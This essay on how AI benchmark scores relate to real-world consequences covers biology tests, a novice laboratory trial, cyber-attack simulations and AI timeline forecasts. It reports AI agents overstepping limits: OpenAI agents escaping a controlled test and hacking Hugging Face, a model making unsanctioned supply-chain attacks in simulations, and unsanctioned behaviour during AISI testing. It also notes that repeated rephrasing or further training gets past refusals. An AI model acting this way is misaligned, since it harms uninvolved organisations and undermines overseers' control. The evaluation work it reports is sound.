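The weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3% on the pathogen test. All 13 outscored the experts, even though the experts answered only questions suited to their own fields. A developer could therefore no longer use this test to argue that any of these models was safe because it scored below experts.

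All-or-nothing marking makes the size of the lead hard to interpret, though. If every virology question had six statements and the answers were independent, Beam's 52% would correspond to judging about 90% of statements correctly, and the experts' 21.1% to about 77%. Beam's score is about two and a half times the experts' when counted by question, but would be less than a fifth higher when counted by statement. Neither measure tests how much Beam could help somebody in a laboratory.

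Reflection AI also gave the models ten DNA design tasks to complete with software. Eleven of the 13 models solved every task at least once in three tries, so this test can do little to rule out dangerous capabilities. But passing its automatic checks doesn't show that the designs would work in a laboratory.

### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

The best evidence on that last step comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the tasks.

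All participants could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

AI seems to have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days earlier. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

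Because so few people finished, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed without AI, the estimate implies that 28% would succeed with it, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The interval makes a tripling of the success rate unlikely but is consistent with a harmful effect, no effect or a doubling. Under the statistical model, the probability of some benefit is 85.5%.

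The comparison of 5.2% with 6.6% is even less informative. With so few participants finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of participants would finish without AI and 27% with it. The 27% was clearly too high, but their prediction that AI would multiply the completion rate by 2.25 could still be right, because the trial's interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

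There are several plausible reasons why strong test scores didn't lead to more finished work. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn from a video. The models also often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and the wrong reagents.

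The trial was easier than a real project in some ways, since participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. That makes their low completion rate somewhat reassuring about what novices could do with mid-2025 models. It is much weaker evidence about people who have more than eight weeks, more practice with AI, or scientific training.

It is also getting old. OpenAI released GPT-5, which has an ECI of 150, during the last weeks of the trial. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at 166. Nobody knows how much those 16 points would help a novice in the laboratory. Newer models could help much more if wrong answers were the main obstacle for novices, but the gain could be small if the main obstacle was manual skill.

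### Attacks on simulated networks

Cybersecurity tests can resemble the real task more closely, because breaking into a simulated network harms nobody. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built two such simulations. One, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take human experts an estimated 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this attack, achieving a complete takeover in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On tasks with many steps, the rate of full completion tends to jump suddenly like this as the average number of completed steps rises.

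The other simulation, "Cooling Tower", involves industrial control systems. Mythos Preview couldn't finish it in April, but AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily show a weakness in attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The failure wasn't proof of safety either. Within weeks, by May, a newer version of the same model had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

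Results also depend on how much computing a model can use. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and results were still improving at that limit. An attacker with a larger token budget might succeed where these attempts failed.

The successes are equally hard to interpret. In these simulations, the attacker starts inside the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but AISI can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

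The missing alarms matter a lot when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time and attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. If defenders notice half of the failures and shut the attacker out after the first one they notice, the chance of ever succeeding falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35), or 46%. If they notice every failure, it is 30%. An attacker with the same test result could therefore be almost certain to succeed or more likely to fail, depending on how many failed attempts the target company notices.

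AISI's shorter cyber tasks have almost reached the limit of what they can measure. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts at least eight hours, on every attempt, with a cap of only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the cap this low so that it can compare models over time and still calculate time horizons, since success rates without the cap are too high for that calculation. AISI is now building harder simulations with active defenders, where failures would again provide some evidence of what models cannot do.

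### When agents under test reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and neither company knew about the hack at first. Epoch AI thinks cybersecurity benchmarks had arguably provided a warning beforehand.

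Unlike a simulation, this incident shows directly that AI agents could get into at least one real organisation's systems. But it is only one point on the mapping from benchmark scores to real-world importance, and an unrepresentative one, because successful break-ins that are discovered make the news, while failed attempts on other companies may leave no public record. We therefore can't calculate a success rate from it.

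The incident also involved harm that nobody asked for, and most capability tests don't measure whether an agent will do that. Directing an agent to attack a network tests only whether it can. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during its own routine cyber testing, and in October it described changes to the security of its evaluations. Agents capable enough to warrant realistic tests may also be able to escape the test environment.

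### Why the public may not notice

If AI had made cyberattacks much more common, we might expect surveys to show it. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares polls from June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 came out, with polls from September 2026. They show no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident.

But a poll can miss a fairly large change. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) surveyed 2,015 adults in October. If the June and September polls were about that size, and 10% of people reported an incident, the difference between the two polls would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. A rise from 10% to 11.5% would probably go undetected, even though it would mean about four million more victims.

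If only a small share of attacks become much more effective, the total number of successful attacks also changes little. Suppose AI agents carry out 2% of all attacks and succeed three times as often as the human attackers they replace. The number of successful attacks rises by only 4%, which would turn 10% into 10.4%. The same models could still be extremely dangerous to the people or organizations they were used against.

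For several other reasons, what a model can do may not match what happens to the public. Criminals may not yet have access to the best models. According to Epoch AI, the leading open-weight model in cybersecurity is as capable as closed models were six or seven months earlier. At that lag, criminals couldn't download a match for Fable 5 until around the end of 2026, well after the September poll. Defenders can use AI too, and AISI notes that some have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities. An attack on a company may also harm its customers much later, or without their ever finding out.

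Many crimes that affect ordinary people don't require breaking into a network. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* found that about nine in ten US adults had encountered a cyberattack or scam attempt, and that 17% had lost money to a scam. Experts interviewed for CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam* think AI is already making fraud worse by making convincing personal messages easier to write. They may be right, but the nine-in-ten figure isn't evidence of this because it doesn't measure change over time. The survey also took place in March and April, before Fable 5 came out.

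The polls are decent evidence against a very large rise in everyday incidents over one summer. They provide little evidence about rare disasters, and even a complete record of past harm would be a poor guide to those. If AI-assisted biological attacks happened at random three times a year on average, there would still be a 5% chance of a year without any.

### Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

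Reflection AI had to make such a judgment before it released Beam in November 2026. It rated the model's effect as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, despite the above-expert biology scores. The company stresses that the written tests don't measure laboratory work or how much a model improves a user's performance.

The trial with novices supports that caution about high scores. But the same caution applies to using the tests as evidence of safety. If a high score shows little about danger because the test is too unlike laboratory work, the developer needs some other reason to believe that the danger is limited.

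One possible reason is that similar models are already available. Beam ranked eighth of 13 on two of the biology tests, tied for third on the virology test, and ranked first by less than a point on the pathogen test. Releasing it may therefore add little to what people can already download. This argument is about the effect of one more release, so it would hold even if all 13 models were dangerous.

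Developers can also point to safeguards. In Reflection AI's tests, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. But if each attempt were independent, someone who rephrased a request ten times would have a 69% chance of getting through at least once. Users can also train an open-weight model further, which may remove the refusals altogether.

When none of this settles the matter, the decision depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent a $10 billion loss if the model has the dangerous ability. The precaution is worth taking if the chance that the model has the ability is above 0.1%. In the earlier example, even a model that failed the harder test had a 0.4% chance of having the ability, so the precaution would be justified. But if only one in a hundred models with the ability would lead to that loss, the break-even probability rises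 to 10%, and failing the harder test would be enough to justify skipping the precaution. Capability tests can't measure how likely the ability is to lead to the loss, because that depends on who wants to cause harm and what other obstacles they face.

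## How forecasts get from scores to dates

To forecast when AI will reach a milestone, people need a trend in some measured quantity and a threshold on the same scale. The date when the trend crosses the threshold means little unless systems past the threshold can do what the milestone describes. Whether they can depends on the mapping from scores to real-world abilities. Developers with safety thresholds have to judge what one score means in practice for a model they have already built, while forecasters have to make that judgment for models that nobody has built yet.

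### What a disagreement about the threshold costs in months

Many forecasts use METR's time horizon as the trend. If the horizon doubles at a constant rate, then:

months to threshold = months per doubling × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

In May 2026, the best 80% horizon on METR's chart was about 3.1 hours. Counting 167 hours as a working month and 2,000 as a working year, the formula gives these waiting times and dates:

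| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 23 months (April 2028) | 40 months (September 2029) | 69 months (February 2032) |
| One working year | 37 months (June 2029) | 65 months (October 2031) | 112 months (September 2035) |
| Three working years | 44 months (January 2030) | 76 months (September 2032) | 131 months (April 2037) |
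| 125 working years | 65 months (October 2031) | 114 months (November 2035) | 196 months (September 2042) |

The longest requirement is 1,500 times the shortest, but at the fastest growth rate the two dates are only 42 months apart. The gap grows to 74 months if the doubling time is seven months, and to more than ten years if it is twelve months. Slower growth therefore delays every date and makes the choice of threshold matter more.

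A slowdown is quite possible. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that recent growth is about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), up from threefold before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months). It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

Growth could also speed up. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 with a timelines forecast that gave weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, reaching the thresholds of one month, one year and 125 years takes 18, 25 and 33 months. The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, because the doubling times add up to 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40. Any threshold, however high, is at most 40 months away, so the date depends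 almost entirely on the assumption that doublings keep getting shorter.

The forecast date also depends on the required success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* projects that AI will complete month-long tasks by mid-2027 at a 50% success rate, and by April 2028 at 80%.

### What the threshold has to stand for

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis notes that METR and others seem to favour a time-horizon threshold of one month, while the AI Futures Project has considered thresholds from about 3 to 125 years. He objects that reaching any of these thresholds doesn't necessarily mean that AI can automate labour. Horizons are measured on tidy tasks, so a forecaster who thinks real jobs are harder has to account for the whole difference by requiring a longer horizon.

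Forecasters can easily account for some differences between tests and jobs by raising the threshold. Wiblin (2026) points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the people METR timed had never seen the code before. Someone who worked with it every day might, in some cases, need only a tenth of the time. A forecaster can allow for that by making the required time horizon ten times longer, which adds 13 months if horizons double every four months. As Lewis observes, people often treat caveats about time horizons this way, and a constant factor hardly changes the date when growth is exponential.

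Other differences can't be treated as a constant factor. Wiblin notes that AI improves fastest where a program can check the result, because developers can then train models on huge numbers of attempts. Coding is only one part of AI research, and takes up less of researchers' time as AI does more of it. A model's horizon on checkable tasks could grow from one year to ten without the model getting any better at choosing what to study. In that case, we couldn't use any required number of coding hours to predict when AI could run a research programme.

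Lewis gives a more extreme example, asking how long an average physicist in 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity. If most would never have managed it, the task has no length in average human time, and extending the horizon chart won't show when AI could do something similar.

Naam thinks the gap between AI's performance on tests and in real work is growing. He finds that the length of task AI could complete with 80% success (its horizon) inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would suggest. If the horizon in real work were always a tenth of the measured one, reaching one working year would take 51 months instead of 37. If it also doubled only every eight months, that would take 101 months. Four months of data from one company can't establish the slower rate, especially as researchers may have been giving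 AI harder work. But if Naam is right, the usual corrections to horizon forecasts are far too small.

### From biological estimates to gaps and anchors

An influential earlier method was based on computing power instead of test scores. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast when developers could afford enough computing power to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She estimated how much they would need partly from biology. Her low estimate was the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations, and her high estimate was the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹.

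If training runs grow fivefold a year, they take 24 years to get from the low estimate to the high one. Cotra weighted these and several estimates in between and got a median of about 2050, which she moved to 2040 two years later. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took more than 10²⁴ operations to train and didn't transform the economy, so the low estimate was wrong for that kind of model. Cotra had given that estimate little weight, but the case still shows that a developer can cross a threshold on schedule without the expected consequence.

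The timelines forecast for *AI 2027* started much closer to the work. One of its methods extrapolated scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, until AI matched the best human results. The forecasters then listed the gaps between the benchmark and the job of a programmer at an AI company, such as longer projects, larger bodies of code, and goals that no program can score. They estimated how long each gap would take to close:

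date of milestone = date the benchmark is saturated + time to close the gaps

This method at least expresses the mapping as a list of gaps measured in months, so critics can dispute each gap separately. Its weakness is that the benchmark provides no more evidence once AI has saturated it, so the rest of the forecast is judgment. The total also depends on whether the gaps close one after another. Four gaps of 3, 6, 6 and 9 months add up to two years, but a company that worked on all of them at once might need only nine months.

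In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this approach with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts milestones such as the Automated Coder. An Automated Coder is an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Because this definition depends on a company's choice, a forecaster has to judge which horizon would lead to that choice.

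In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the forecaster's judgment of the time horizon required for an Automated Coder determines how much "effective compute" the model assumes is needed to build one. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, multiplied by gains from better algorithms. The model then projects how quickly effective compute will grow, including any speed-up from AI that helps with research, and gives the date when it reaches the required amount.

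The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. The group attributes much of the change to expecting less help from AI before that point. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (Isshiki, 2026) gives representative dates of May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The group defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

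In August 2026, the group added evidence from uplift and revenue. Both are closer to real consequences than a time horizon is, but each still needs a threshold. For example, a forecaster might expect an Automated Coder when OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reaches $1 trillion a year. Their revenue was $105 billion a year in August, so this would take 13 months at their 2026 growth rate of 7.5 times a year, or 25 months if growth slowed to threefold. If the threshold were $10 trillion, it would take another 14 or 25 months. Nobody has seen a company with an Automated Coder, so nobody knows which threshold is right, or whether revenue determines when one arrives.

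### Thresholds that forecasters can revise

The best defence of such thresholds is that people can see and dispute them. If a forecaster gives only a date, such as 2030, readers can't tell whether it rests on a slow trend, a high threshold or a hunch. Stating the trend and the threshold separately lets readers change either one and recalculate the date.

Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, did this in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, cutting the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three working years to one. By the formula above, a threefold cut removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months if horizons double every four months, or by about eleven if they double every seven. On the curve where each doubling takes less time than the last, the date moves forward by only about two months.

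Being open about the threshold makes the disagreement clear but can't resolve it. Lewis's objection applies to a one-year threshold as much as to a three-year one, since neither is based on observing how much human coding a company still needs at that horizon. Kokotajlo could have good reasons for lowering the threshold, such as experience with recent coding agents, but those reasons would be evidence about the mapping, which the horizon chart can't provide.

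### Why expert panels give later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and a group of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel's median chance of arrival before 2100 was 80%. Someone who gave that chance and the 2050 date would think AGI 40% likely by 2050, half of 80%.

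The institute also found that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. This is consistent with such late dates. A definition that covers every occupation sets the threshold at AI's weakest field, so rapid progress in coding and mathematics may bring AI little closer to meeting it. The respondents could also expect current trends to slow.

Another explanation is that the forecasters think the mapping is flat, so that even large gains in scores bring small gains in practical ability. Their answers don't show whether they believe this. We could find out by asking how their dates change when they learn that scores rose faster than they expected. Suppose someone expects the ECI to rise 5 points a year and puts AGI 24 years away, which implies a threshold 120 points above today's level. If they then accept a rate of 14 points a year, the same threshold is less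 than nine years away. To keep the original date, they would have to raise the threshold to 336 points above today's level or expect a sharp slowdown.

A one-off surprise should have a smaller effect. If scores are a year ahead of the forecast but then grow at the expected rate, the date should move only a year earlier. So a forecaster who underestimated benchmarks can reasonably keep a late date, but only if they can say which of these beliefs supports it. We can't tell this from the panel's medians, because the person with the median answer on benchmarks may not be the one with the median answer on AGI.

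### How METR measured the pace of research at Anthropic

The largest disagreement about trends concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If better models help researchers build the next models sooner, extrapolating from past growth may greatly underestimate future growth. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that in some economic models, automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

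METR staff spent from 12 August to 29 October 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its researchers. Cunningham, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

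"Pace" here mainly means the slope of a benchmark index. METR fitted lines to the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on the company's own version of the ECI. According to Globaia, scores rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. The ratio of the two slopes depends on which models the comparison includes:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
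|---|---|
| Anthropic's released and internal models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's own figure, from its report on the model Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| Trend that also includes other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 and 3 both plausible) |

METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's mainly because METR had data on newer unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the internal results rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in the rate, which someone who looked only at public models could argue for. According to METR, 1.4 is closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, since some of its speed-up was then just catching up, but too low if the rivals' earlier models were better tuned to these benchmarks.

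Comparing the two slopes assumes that the index's points are evenly spaced. If each point gained since October 2025 represented only half as much improvement as an earlier one, progress would have continued at about 15 of the old points a year, with no acceleration. Nobody has shown that the scale shrinks this much, but Todd suspects that Anthropic's version of the index leans towards coding and agent tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warnings that the index covers easily checked tasks, that it could exaggerate the improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 20 points a year, the recent rate of 29 would be only 1.45 times as fast.

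METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thinks other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. This attribution is much harder to check than the slopes because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

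### Why researchers' own estimates are higher

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR found. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. They had reported half that gain a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In February, the median answer for Claude Opus 4.6 was a doubling of productivity, according to Todd.

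METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered quickly, and because programmers in its first trial had believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised another Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Even if the answers were accurate, a company whose researchers each work 12 times as fast would speed up by less than that overall. If AI sped up 55% of the research process twelvefold and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would go about twice as fast. Experiments that have to wait for scarce computers could easily make up much of the rest. So the polls are compatible with METR's estimate, but they add little support for any particular number.

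Counts of code have a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argues in a July note for METR that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise still implies that coding agents more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. That conclusion depends on how easily code can replace the other things research needs, which a count of lines doesn't measure.

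In September, Anthropic also published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Favaro and Wright, 2026), which divides the company's AI research and development into 378 kinds of task and rates AI's role in each on Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). At the second-highest level, Claude does most of the task from a general request, and a person approves the result. The share of work at that level rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, and none of the work was fully automated.

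Claude-based ratings matched staff ratings exactly 59% of the time, while two staff members agreed exactly only 35% of the time. The ratings therefore seem reasonably consistent, but they measure AI's role, not how much faster the work goes. If the 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. A speed-up of 1.7 times would also require AI to cut the time for the remaining work by about 20%, which is plausible because AI collaborates on most of it. So the September figure fits METR's estimate but doesn't confirm it.

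In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd extrapolates the same figures to near-full automation by the end of 2027. The share rose about 5 points a month from March to August, and at that rate it would reach 100% in November 2027. But the figures cover work that Claude leads with a person's approval, and the last tasks to change may be the hardest. In Epoch AI's map of the same kind of work, people still make most of the decisions about what to study and how to allocate computing power.

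### What forecasters concluded from the November study

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its study, six members of the AI Futures Project updated their forecasts. They took METR's figures, a doubled pace of progress with 80% of the speed-up due to AI, and concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Applying the 80% to the logarithm of the speed-up gives the same figure, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.

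According to Globaia's summary, all six now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Such a system could do all of an AI company's coding and choose research directions as well as the company's best people. The six give a 35% to 65% chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at almost every cognitive task will arrive before 2028.

In December 2025, the earlier model's representative date for an Automated Coder was May 2031. The forecasters now expect a more demanding milestone in 2027. For most of that period, the public ECI kept rising at roughly its usual rate. It reached 174 in November with Claude Fable 5.2, 8 points above GPT-6 Astra's September score, but one model isn't enough to tell whether the rate has changed. The forecast moved earlier largely because of the forecasters' beliefs about what happens inside AI companies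 and how much AI's help speeds up further progress.

That feedback accounts for much of the range in forecasts for 2027. If today's doubled pace continues, the year will bring roughly two years of progress at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, the group's model gives four or five years of progress. Scheme points out that METR's data isn't yet enough to tell these cases apart. Globaia reports that if one unusually large training run caused the jump, and the real speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times, superintelligence would come around 2030 rather than 2027.

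The horizon formula gives a rough check on these dates. If 5 index points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, a gain of 29 points a year doubles the horizon about every two months. Starting from 3.1 hours in May 2026, the horizon would reach one year around the end of 2027 and 125 years in early 2029. This supports the AI Futures Project's dates only if Anthropic's index points are the same size as Epoch AI's, the formula holds far beyond its tested range, and a one-year horizon is enough.

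Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat a possibility as the expected outcome. He also thinks many of them should have updated months earlier, because AI companies had already been describing this pace.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

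Forecasts of scores and forecasts of consequences should be graded separately, because a forecaster can be right about the trend in scores and wrong about how scores map to consequences. So far, *AI 2027* has been less accurate about scores than about consequences. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the superhuman coder that the scenario placed in March 2027, 23 months after publication, would arrive about a year late.

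But AI's speed-up of AI research, which is closer to a real-world consequence than scores are, was 1.7-fold in October 2026, about five months ahead of the scenario. If both grades are right, the scenario overestimated how fast scores would rise in 2025 and slightly underestimated how much AI would help researchers a year later. However, the second grade depends on METR's largely redacted evidence, and scores may have caught up since the first grade.

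A scenario can also differ from its authors' central forecast. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group wrote AI 2027 because few existing scenarios tried to follow events all the way through. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, explained at the time that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that other members had later medians. It suggested reading the story as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, so the group should have expected real events to fall somewhat behind it.

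Their later forecasts erred in the other direction, underestimating progress. In August 2026, the group said better evidence had made it somewhat more confident. At the time, its most bullish member gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be as fast as METR reported three months later. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team also hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

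Forecasts of other consequences have been too high. Experts overestimated what AI would do for ordinary users: how much time it would save programmers in METR's first trial, and how many novices would finish the laboratory trial with its help. The institute's panel, in contrast, underestimated benchmark scores, and forecasters have also underestimated the effect of scores inside one AI company. These cases are too few and too different to support a general correction, but they are evidence against adjusting every forecast in the same direction.

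Forecasts with vague milestones are harder to grade. Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make this prediction falsifiable. It credits the company for making a prediction but says more precise definitions and intermediate predictions would have helped, and it considers the forecast unlikely to come true. An intermediate prediction about consequences would test the mapping from scores to real-world importance before the final date, whereas a prediction about the next index score would test only the trend in scores. For example, a company could predict how much of its research would continue if its staff took a month off.
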